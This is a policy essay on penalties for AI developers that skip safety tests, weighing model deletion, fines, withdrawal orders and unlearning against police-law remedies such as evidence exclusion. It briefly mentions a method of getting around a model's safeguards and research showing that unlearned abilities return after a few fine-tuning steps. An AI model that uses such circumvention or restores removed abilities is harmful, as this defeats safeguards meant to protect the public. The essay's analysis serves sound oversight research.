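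Of these cases, Rite Aid's most resembles one in which a developer skips a safety process. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters without first testing the system's accuracy, and that the system wrongly flagged innocent customers. But the FTC acted after people had been harmed, and it objected to much else about how Rite Aid ran the system. None of these orders covered a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) or required the destruction of a model solely because its developer had skipped a safety test.

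It is also unclear whether a deletion order would survive a legal challenge. Wilf-Townsend (2025) found that no court had ruled on such an order, because the FTC obtains them almost entirely through settlements. In the Ring order (FTC, 2023), the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to appeal. A company with little to lose has no reason to spend years in court, but a developer that could lose a model worth billions would probably fight the order.

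Such a developer could argue that the FTC lacks the power to order deletion. In 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the law the FTC uses to seek injunctions does not let the agency recover a company's past profits. Wilf-Townsend expects deletion orders to survive that ruling because they prevent future use of a model and don't demand money. His reading is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison with disgorgement, because the FTC has more legal power to order deletion to prevent future harm than to take back a past gain.

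Nobody appears to have measured whether these orders changed how other companies behave. The commissioners' claims about deterrence therefore rest on reasoning about incentives, and there is even less evidence for them than for similar claims about the police.

### The FTC since 2025

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The first clear result, described in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), came in December 2025, when the FTC canceled an order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews. Rytr had agreed to the order, which barred it from offering any service for generating such reviews. The FTC concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law and that the restriction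 burdened innovation without helping the public.

Rytr did not have to delete a model, but the FTC has also become warier of deletion. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition models. Neither that settlement nor one with Disney over children's privacy required anyone to delete anything.

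Clarifai deleted the photos and models anyway. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted 3 million photos. Nine days later it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who had criticized the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Clarifai had received the photos a dozen years earlier, so it may have given up very little.

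The FTC still acts against companies that make false claims about AI products, and it might use the same power against a developer that falsely claimed to have tested a model. The result can be mild, as an example from DiResta shows. Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text had learned from a broad range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic writing. The final order bars Workado from making false or unsupported claims.

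A developer deciding in late 2026 whether to skip a test would have little reason to fear that the FTC would order it to delete its model. New commissioners could change the policy, but a model loses value so quickly that a change in a few years might come too late to matter.

### Copyright owners who ask for destruction

Copyright law offers a more explicit route. The Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 503(b)) allows a court to order the destruction of unlawful copies and of "articles by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. Congress had things like printing plates and molds in mind. A model that can reproduce a copyrighted text almost word for word arguably works like a plate, even if its developer has deleted the text.

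The *New York Times* relies on this provision in its lawsuit against OpenAI, asking the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate the newspaper's work, along with the datasets. By early 2024, four of sixteen copyright complaints about generative AI explicitly asked for models to be destroyed, according to a count by the law professor Pamela Samuelson that Wilf-Townsend cites. The *Times* case was still pending in November 2026.

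A court could decline to order destruction even if the copyright owner won, because under the statute it "may" order destruction but doesn't have to. Judges apply the usual test for a permanent injunction. They ask whether the copyright owner has suffered harm that money can't repair, whether a payment would be inadequate, which side would suffer more, and what would serve the public interest. OpenAI could offer to pay for the articles or block its models from reproducing them, and destroying the models would leave millions of users worse off.

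The largest copyright settlement with an AI developer did not require Anthropic to delete or retrain any version of Claude. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training its models on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay the authors $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate collections, together with copies made from them. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

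This was consistent with Alsup's ruling, which found the library unlawful but not the training. But what a developer must delete depends on how a court defines the wrong. If keeping pirated files and training on them are treated as separate acts, a developer can comply by deleting the files and still keep everything the model learned.

### Who could take a frontier model off the market

The European Commission has the clearest power to do this. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against deliberate misuse. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses can be fined. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use them.

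Skipping a test could therefore lead to a frontier model being withdrawn in Europe. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as keeping it from reaching the market, and recalling one as getting it back or disabling it. If the Commission interprets these words similarly for models, the developer would still keep part of its gain, because it could keep the weights, continue to use them in research and sell access elsewhere.

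The United States has no comparable law. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the US, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when a system could resume. American state laws mostly require developers to assess or report risks and don't give officials the power to halt a model.

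Yet in June 2026 the US government got two leading models withdrawn within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, with safeguards that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of approved organizations received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards lifted. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

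The government cited a demonstrated method of getting around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. The company then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. The government restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

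Perez notes that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier stated that it did not authorize requiring companies to get government approval before developing new models. The episode is weak evidence about forfeiture because the government was trying to remove a danger and had not accused Anthropic of skipping a required step. But it does show that officials can act against a valuable model much faster than the FTC did against Cambridge Analytica, and that they may reverse their decision just as fast when the developer offers a fix.

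In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If Florida won on the first request, OpenAI would have to accept outside safeguards before it could continue developing models, but it would not necessarily lose any model it already has.

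California's lawsuit of November 16 is closer to a case about neglected safety processes. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026) that the state blames inadequate safeguards for the Hugging Face break-in and considers the attack foreseeable. If California proves this, a judge would still have to decide whether the remedy should apply to the models, OpenAI's testing procedures or only its finances.

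Congress was considering broader powers by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
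- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

None of these proposals is law. The MONITOR Act would make a skipped safety process easiest to prove, because a regulator would only have to check whether the developer had approval. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might notice a violation before release, when deletion would still take away most of what the developer stood to gain.

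### Why judges avoid remedies that seem too harsh

A judge who doesn't want to free a guilty defendant can accept the officer's account of the search, apply an exception, or decide that the search was lawful. Deciding that it was lawful narrows everyone's rights, because later courts may follow the decision in cases about innocent people.

Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge, argued in *The Exclusionary Rule* (2003) that judges tend to find that the police acted properly when the defendant is plainly guilty of something serious and the legal question is close. He blamed exclusion for much of the decline in Americans' privacy rights. Stuntz thought it was good for judges to see the consequences of the rules they write, but Calabresi argued that seeing them may lead judges to change the rules.

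Calabresi was describing his own profession, so his account is valuable, but it doesn't measure the effect. *Cognitive Cleansing* (Sood, 2015) tested part of the idea in experiments on ordinary people. They were more willing to admit illegally obtained evidence when the defendant had sold heroin to high school students than when he had sold marijuana to cancer patients. They were also more inclined to believe that the police would have found the evidence anyway. The seriousness of the crime is irrelevant to that question, so their wish to punish seems to have affected their view of the facts. Judges have more training, but they have to answer the same hypothetical question.

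Orfield's interviews in Chicago and Canon's survey of public defenders also suggested that some judges were reluctant to exclude evidence. Together with Sood's experiments, they make it likely that this reluctance is part of why courts so rarely exclude evidence in murder and rape cases, though those cases also depend on searches less often.

A judge asked to order the deletion of a popular model would feel similar pressure. Hospitals, schools and software companies that had done nothing wrong might depend on it, and the developer's employees and investors would object. The judge could avoid ordering deletion by reading the testing requirement narrowly, or by finding that the developer had substantially complied or that the model would have passed. Any of these rulings would help the next developer that skipped a test.

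The Rytr case may be a small example of a regulator changing its reading of the law when it could have issued a milder order instead. The FTC decided that Rytr had not violated the law, partly by adopting the reasoning of a commissioner who feared "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". The change of administration is probably the main explanation, since the same commissioner had dissented from the original decision and now led the agency. Still, the new reading of the law will protect other companies as well as Rytr.

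A milder remedy can deter more than deletion if judges are more willing to order it. Suppose deletion would cost a developer $500 million, but judges would order it in only 5% of proven cases. The expected loss from a proven violation would be $25 million. If a suspension would cost $100 million and judges would order it in half of proven cases, the expected loss would be $50 million. A law that threatens only deletion could therefore deter less than the size of the penalty suggests. These percentages are invented, and no one has measured how often judges would order either remedy.

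### A test for when to delete

Wilf-Townsend proposes using deletion more selectively. A court would begin by roughly estimating the model's value and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. It wouldn't need precise figures to see that one novel contributed little to GPT-4. If most of the value came from the unlawful data, deletion would usually be appropriate.

A court would also consider how culpable the developer was. A developer that knowingly or repeatedly broke the law could lose a model even if the loss exceeded its unlawful gain. A developer that reasonably relied on a supplier's assurances about a dataset would be more likely to keep its model.

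The court would also compare the hardship to each side. Wilf-Townsend draws on cases in which a landowner builds partly on a neighbor's land. Courts usually let the building stand and have the builder pay for the land if the intrusion is small, removal would be very expensive and the builder didn't know about the mistake. But courts tilt the comparison against the person who broke the law, and they often order removal when the difference in hardship isn't large. In AI cases, they would also consider the effects on customers who rely on the model and on other people it might harm.

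Finally, the court would ask whether a less destructive remedy would solve the problem. The developer might be able to filter the model's outputs, train it further or remove the influence of particular data. Wilf-Townsend warns that methods for removing that influence, known as unlearning, are still imperfect and can make a model perform worse.

He advises public agencies to be especially careful with deletion orders. If a private plaintiff wins one, the developer can pay the plaintiff not to enforce it, so the model survives if it is worth more to the developer than its deletion is to the plaintiff. An agency can't properly sell a company permission to keep benefiting from a violation, so its order is more likely to destroy a valuable model.

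The test needs adapting for a skipped safety process, because its first question doesn't help when the violation added nothing to the model. Culpability may be easy to prove if an executive knew about the duty and released the model anyway. But the hardship to the public depends on how dangerous the model is, which the skipped process should have shown.

Courts and regulators looking for an alternative to deletion would then usually order a suspension until the developer completes the test, and add a penalty for deterrence. Deletion would be appropriate mainly if the model failed the test and the developer couldn't make it safe.

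### Checking that a model is gone

A regulator can see whether a company still sells a model, but it can't easily tell whether the company has kept a copy. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also keep backups and versions saved during training, often in several data centers. A search that finds no copies is therefore weak evidence that the company obeyed the order.

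Regulators have therefore relied mostly on the company's word. WW and Kurbo had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they had destroyed any affected models. Clarifai certified that it had deleted the OkCupid photos. Paravision had to report on its compliance, and the FTC agreed to publish the report, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. Publication lets former employees and competitors look for false statements, but outsiders can't search the company's computers.

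The threat of a perjury charge makes someone personally responsible, which helps when the executives who profited from a violation might otherwise lose nothing. The threat works only if a false statement could be discovered. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, Facebook accepted certificates of deletion, but some of the material survived. Those certificates were private assurances, not sworn statements to a regulator, but they show that a certificate is weak evidence of deletion if nobody checks it.

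Successor models are harder still to detect. If a developer copies a model and trains the copy a little further, most of the weights will probably change only slightly, so an expert who has both models can recognize the relationship. If the developer instead distills the old model into a new one, the new weights may look completely different. Similar answers from the two models wouldn't prove distillation, because models trained separately on the same public text may also answer alike. An investigator would need records of the training data, which a dishonest developer could falsify.

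Complete deletion can also destroy evidence. An expert may need to compare the deleted model with a successor to check whether the successor derives from it. A court may need the deleted model to find out whether it would have passed the skipped test, and people suing over the harm it caused may need it too. A neutral expert could keep one sealed, encrypted copy until these questions were settled. That copy would need protection from theft, especially if the model was dangerous.

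Regulators could improve their chances of confirming deletion by preserving records before they announce an investigation and by requiring developers to log every copy of their most valuable models. They could also compare those logs with cloud companies' records and protect employees who report a hidden copy. These steps are easier if the rules apply before anything goes wrong, because a developer under investigation has a motive to omit information.

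If the weights are already public, none of these measures can bring them back. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which have been copied millions of times and used by tens of thousands of developers to build software. A developer that expected a deletion order might publish the weights first. It would lose exclusive control of the model but could still benefit from other people's improvements, unless the order also barred it from using them.

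A ban on selling a model is much easier to check than an order to delete it. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, customers knew at once, and they would have noticed if the company had kept selling them. Secret internal use would have been harder to detect.

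## Other penalties compared with deletion

Another penalty might deter developers better than deletion, because regulators rarely order a company to delete a valuable model and have trouble checking that the company has complied. Lawyers have looked for alternatives to the exclusionary rule for decades. In *Enforcing the Fourth Amendment* (1975), Geller discussed new kinds of damages suits, criminal prosecution of officers, an ombudsman and outside discipline.

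### Making the police pay

Slobogin, in *Why Liberals Should Chuck the Exclusionary Rule* (1999), proposed replacing exclusion with damages. Anyone whose rights the police violated would receive a sum fixed in advance, so nobody would have to put a price on the lost privacy. An officer who broke the law knowingly or recklessly would pay personally, and the department would pay for every other violation. A judge would decide each claim, and the state would pay for the victim's lawyer.

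Unlike exclusion, this would also help innocent people. Vanderbilt Law School's *How to Hold Police and Criminals Accountable* describes a later version in which the state would seek the penalty. Slobogin expects officers facing a real penalty to take the extra steps that make a search lawful, so courts could convict more guilty people.

*An Invitation to Dialogue* (Perrin, Caldwell and Chase, 1999), by the Pepperdine law professors who surveyed officers in Ventura County, proposes keeping exclusion only for intentional violations. Victims of other violations could complain to a new agency, modeled on the one that handles housing and job discrimination in California. The agency would investigate and argue the victim's case before an administrative judge. Officers who had acted unreasonably would owe damages, including a fixed sum for each violation, but a department would be liable only if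 its own policies or customs caused the violation.

Totten and colleagues objected that officers would lie more if telling the truth could mean losing their homes, and would hold back from lawful police work. But they pointed out that California agencies must pay any non-punitive damages awarded against their officers. If that rule applied to the new remedy, few officers would have to fear losing their homes, and the remedy would deter them less.

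In the survey, 57% of the officers said that exclusion served the justice system well and that no alternative was necessary, while only 2% chose fines as a substitute. The low support for fines may be evidence that they would deter officers more, since people seldom ask for the penalty they fear most.

Neither proposal has had a real test. Dripps noted in 2010 that no legislature had adopted Slobogin's plan. Krent, in *How to Move Beyond the Exclusionary Rule*, asked whether *Mapp* would allow a legislature to enact the Pepperdine remedy.

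### Who pays when victims sue

In *Hudson*, Justice Scalia argued that victims of police misconduct could now sue for damages, so courts had less need to exclude evidence than in 1961. Davies, in *An Account of Mapp v. Ohio*, gives reason to doubt this. The Supreme Court had already allowed such suits against state and local police a few months before it decided *Mapp* that year, and it has since made them harder to win by expanding qualified immunity.

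Qualified immunity protects officers from paying damages unless they violated "clearly established" law. The Court has said it covers "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law". Whether a search was reasonable usually depends on its particular facts, so a victim may struggle to find an earlier ruling with similar enough facts. Davies concludes that the damages remedy hardly exists, and adds that Scalia knew this because he had written one of the main decisions on immunity.

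Davies exaggerates, because many people do win money from the police. Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, collected records from 44 of the largest US police agencies for 2006 to 2011. Plaintiffs won or settled about 9,225 civil rights cases and received more than $730 million, an average of roughly $79,000 per case. But these cases included beatings and false arrests as well as searches. The dissent in *Hudson* said that nobody had cited a case in which a victim of the violation at issue, police entering without waiting, won more than a token sum. According to the textbook *Introduction to Monetary Damages*, a victim who loses must pay his own lawyer, so lawyers working for a share of the award avoid cases that are weak or worth little.

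The officers contributed in 0.41% of the cases, about 38, and paid 0.02% of the $730 million. Their employers paid the rest, even when they had fired or prosecuted the officer or when a law or policy forbade them to pay. Juries also awarded $3.9 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the wrongdoer, and officers paid none of it. New York accounted for 34 of the cases in which officers contributed. Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014) reports that officers' median payment there was $2,125. The one New York officer who paid a whole settlement had been off duty when his dog attacked someone.

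This is a serious problem for Slobogin's plan to make reckless officers pay, since cities would probably find ways to pay on their behalf. His plan to charge departments for other violations could still work, but only if the payments hurt the department. In *How Governments Pay* (2016), Schwartz found that half of 100 police agencies contributed in some way to the cost of lawsuits. Some paid millions without having less to spend on anything else, because their city included money for lawsuits in their annual budget, took back whatever they didn't spend, and covered any excess.

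Small towns that relied on insurance faced more pressure, because after a run of lawsuits an insurer could demand changes to police rules or the removal of particular officers before renewing coverage. Some departments that refused lost their insurance and closed. Insurers might put similar pressure on small AI developers, but the largest developers could probably pay for most claims themselves.

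### Suppressing evidence unless the police reform

Dripps has proposed two ways of using suppression as a threat. In 2001 he suggested that courts suppress illegally obtained evidence unless the government paid damages. He later abandoned this idea because judges would have to set the damages at the right level. The government would always pay and carry on as before if the damages were too low. If they were too high, it would always give up the evidence, just as it does under ordinary suppression.

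His second proposal would require reform instead of payment. A judge who found a search illegal would suppress the evidence unless the police proved that they had taken specific steps to prevent a repetition, such as retraining or disciplining the officer. In *Herring*, where a county's computer still listed a canceled warrant, the judge could have asked the sheriff how he was fixing the records. If the sheriff was doing nothing, the judge would have suppressed the drugs and pistol.

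Dripps calls this "virtual deterrence". He argues that courts suppress evidence in the hope that the police will reform, so they might as well demand the reform. He also expects judges to find more searches illegal if doing so no longer means freeing an obviously guilty person.

He admits that the police might not keep their promises. Officers sent for ten hours of retraining might spend the time in a bar complaining about the judge, so he would have outsiders, such as law professors or retired judges, do the training. If judges accepted token reforms, defendants would gain nothing by winning and might also stop challenging searches. Because of the extra procedure, he would use the idea mainly in serious cases and where courts now admit the evidence under an exception.

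Under the proposal, the police could also wait to reform until a court caught them. They would keep the evidence from the first illegal search, and from any others that nobody challenged. The proposal is better suited to correcting careless departments than to deterring deliberate violations.

### How a conditional deletion order could work

A court could apply the same idea to a developer that had skipped a safety test. It would order the developer to delete the model by a certain date unless the developer met four conditions:

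- It stops selling and using the model until outside experts have tested it.
- It fixes any serious problem they find.
- It pays back what it earned by releasing the model early.
- It gives someone outside the product team the power to stop future releases, and lets an independent monitor check this.

Setting the payment would be easier than in police cases, because a developer has weekly sales figures, while a search of someone's bedroom has no market price. Courts might also be more willing to rule against a developer if hospitals and other customers would probably get the model back.

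However, a developer threatened with deletion will accept conditions only up to the cost of losing the model. In the earlier example, the developer gained $200 million by skipping a step and could rebuild the model for $500 million, including the cost of the delay, so it would give up the model rather than accept conditions that cost more than $500 million. If it had only a 20% chance of facing such an order, its expected loss would be at most $100 million, too little to outweigh its gain. If the chance rose to 50% because courts were more willing to act, the conditions would have to cost more than $400 million to deter it. A fine that the developer owed whether or not it kept the model would avoid this limit.

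The comparison with the police has other problems. The court would have to suspend the model while the case went on, because the model could otherwise keep earning money or causing harm. Police departments make searches every day, so better training soon protects other people, but a developer may release only a few major models a year. The developer could also abandon its new procedures once the monitor left.

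### Fines under current AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large AI developers publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which could include skipping a test it had promised to run. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

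Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table compares these maximums with the illustrative $200 million gain. The turnover figures are also illustrative.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of the gain | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | 0.5% | Even a certain fine is too small |
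| RAISE Act, first violation | $1m | 0.5% | Even a certain fine is too small |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3m | 1.5% | Even a certain fine is too small |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $10bn | $300m | 150% | Above 67% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $40bn | $1.2bn | 600% | Above 17% |

A $1 million fine is trivial as a financial penalty for a profitable shortcut. California would have to prove 200 separate violations to take back the gain, or 1,000 if it caught only one developer in five. However, a fine might also bring bad publicity or lawsuits that cost the developer more than the fine.

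The European maximum could deter a large developer if the Commission imposed fines close to it. In privacy cases, European regulators have often set fines well below the legal limit. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The fine was about 1% of the company's turnover, while the law allowed 4%. If the Commission also used a quarter of its maximum, a developer with a turnover of $10 billion would pay $75 million, less than half the illustrative gain.

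A higher maximum fine would be easy to write into law. Unlike deletion, a fine doesn't take a product away from customers, and a regulator can check that the developer has paid it. But a fine leaves a dangerous model on sale, so it can't replace an order to withdraw the model.

### Delays, executives and licenses

A ban on release until the developer completes the skipped step works best if it applies from the beginning. If the law requires approval before release, a developer that obeys earns nothing before approval, and customers will notice if it releases without approval. A ban that begins only after someone discovers the violation is much weaker and, like a late head-start injunction, must be combined with a payment.

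Personal liability targets the people who decide to skip a test. The executive in the earlier example expected to gain $3 million by skipping one. If a regulator had a 20% chance of catching the violation, the threat of losing her $5 million bonus would reduce her expected gain to $2 million. Adding a personal fine of $10 million if she were caught would reduce it to zero.

Few executives would accept a job in which they could owe $10 million for an honest mistake, so the law would have to limit the penalty to deliberate violations. US law on company accounts does this. Chief executives must certify their company's financial reports, and one who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Requiring a similar certification before each model release would make it harder to blame a junior employee. But if the company could pay the executive's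 fine, the result might be the same as in Schwartz's police cases. Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act fines executives for a skipped test.

Revoking a license would be the harshest penalty, because it could stop a developer from selling any model, but neither the United States nor the EU currently licenses developers of frontier models. The collapse of Arthur Andersen is a reason to be cautious about penalties this severe. The accounting firm gave up auditing public companies after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into Enron. Tens of thousands of employees, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron, had to find other work. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained.

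| Penalty | What it takes | How soon | How certain | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The model, up to the cost of replacing it | After a case, possibly years later | Low, because regulators hesitate and can't easily check | The company and its customers |
| Fine | Money, up to the legal maximum | After a case | Higher, if someone discovers the violation | The company |
| Ban until tested | Sales during the wait | Immediately, if the law requires approval first | High for public sales, low for internal use | The company and its customers |
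| Personal liability | Money, a career or liberty | After a case, even if the person has left | Low, unless someone had to sign | The executive |
| Loss of license | All sales that need the license | Once the regulator suspends it | Low, because of the harm to others | The whole company and its customers |
| Capability rollback | One ability, or the latest training | After a case | Uncertain, because the ability may return | The company and some customers |

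### Removing one ability

Capability rollback, which returns a model to an earlier version, takes away less than deletion, so courts might order it more readily. It suits a developer that trained beyond a legal limit, but it does little about a skipped test, because a version from a week earlier would be just as untested and the developer would still have gained time. Rollback becomes useful if a late test finds a dangerous ability, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a biological weapon.

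*AI model disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2024) describes five ways to remove or limit the influence of particular training data. Its four authors all worked for Amazon's cloud-computing business, which has an interest in alternatives to destroying models.

Two of the methods work on a model that already exists. The developer can retrain the model without the data, starting from a version saved before the data were used, if there is one. Retraining is expensive but guarantees that the data have no influence. The developer can instead use unlearning, which is cheaper, but nobody can prove that it has worked on a large model.

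The other three methods require planning. A developer can train separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data and later discard one part. It can add random noise during training so that no small portion of the data has much influence. It can also train the final model on artificial data that imitate the original. All three can make a model less accurate. In a 2023 version of the paper, Achille and colleagues reported that a model for identifying flowers was right 96% of the time when trained on real pictures and 52% when trained on artificial ones.

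Unlearning methods remove the influence of known data, but a dangerous ability may come from thousands of harmless-looking sources. The ability can also return after it has been removed. Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods. A full training run takes many thousands of steps, so a developer that kept the weights could reverse the remedy with relatively little computation.

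Other experiments had better results when the researchers intervened earlier or retrained more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological weapons from the data before training. Their models resisted attempts to teach them the subject over 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, but they could still use the information if a prompt contained it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to a model, partly scrambled the weights of a copy, and trained the copy on the unlearned model's outputs. The removed ability was about as hard to restore as in a model that had never seen the data. The method used 60% to 80% of the computing power needed to train from scratch.

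These experiments used models much smaller than commercial ones, and the results may not hold for frontier models. They suggest that a court can choose between a cheap removal that the developer can easily reverse and a durable one that costs nearly as much as a new model. The cheap removal may still protect the public if the developer wants to comply and keeps the weights secret, but it is a poor penalty for a developer that a court has found to have broken the law deliberately.

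### What changes companies' behavior

Simpson and colleagues (2014) reviewed research on what stops companies from breaking the law in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* and found little consistent evidence that new laws or punishments work on their own. In a later review, *What Works?*, the same group favored combining measures and found that regular inspections looked promising when officials also explained to companies how to comply.

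*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution at an American pulp or paper mill reduced violations by mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they now took the regulator more seriously. Warnings and other penalties without a fine had no detectable effect.

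Regulators already measured what the mills discharged, so the owners knew that regulators would probably detect a violation. A developer that skips a test leaves nothing comparable to measure. The result supports fining developers promptly where regulators can see violations, but it doesn't show that a larger fine can make up for poor detection.

Inspections can improve detection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares businesses that California's workplace safety agency chose at random for inspection with similar businesses it had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than most research on corporate crime. A regulator could pick released models at random and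 ask for the complete test records.

Publicity can also deter violations. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied press releases that the federal workplace safety agency issued about companies with large penalties. Nearby businesses in the same industry then committed far fewer violations. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 additional inspections to get the same effect as one press release.

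Part of that effect may depend on local newspapers, workers and unions, and a frontier developer already gets plenty of bad press. But business customers who need a reliable supplier might care that a developer had skipped a promised test. Publishing each proven violation would cost a regulator very little, and the regulator could do it long before the courts decided whether to order deletion.
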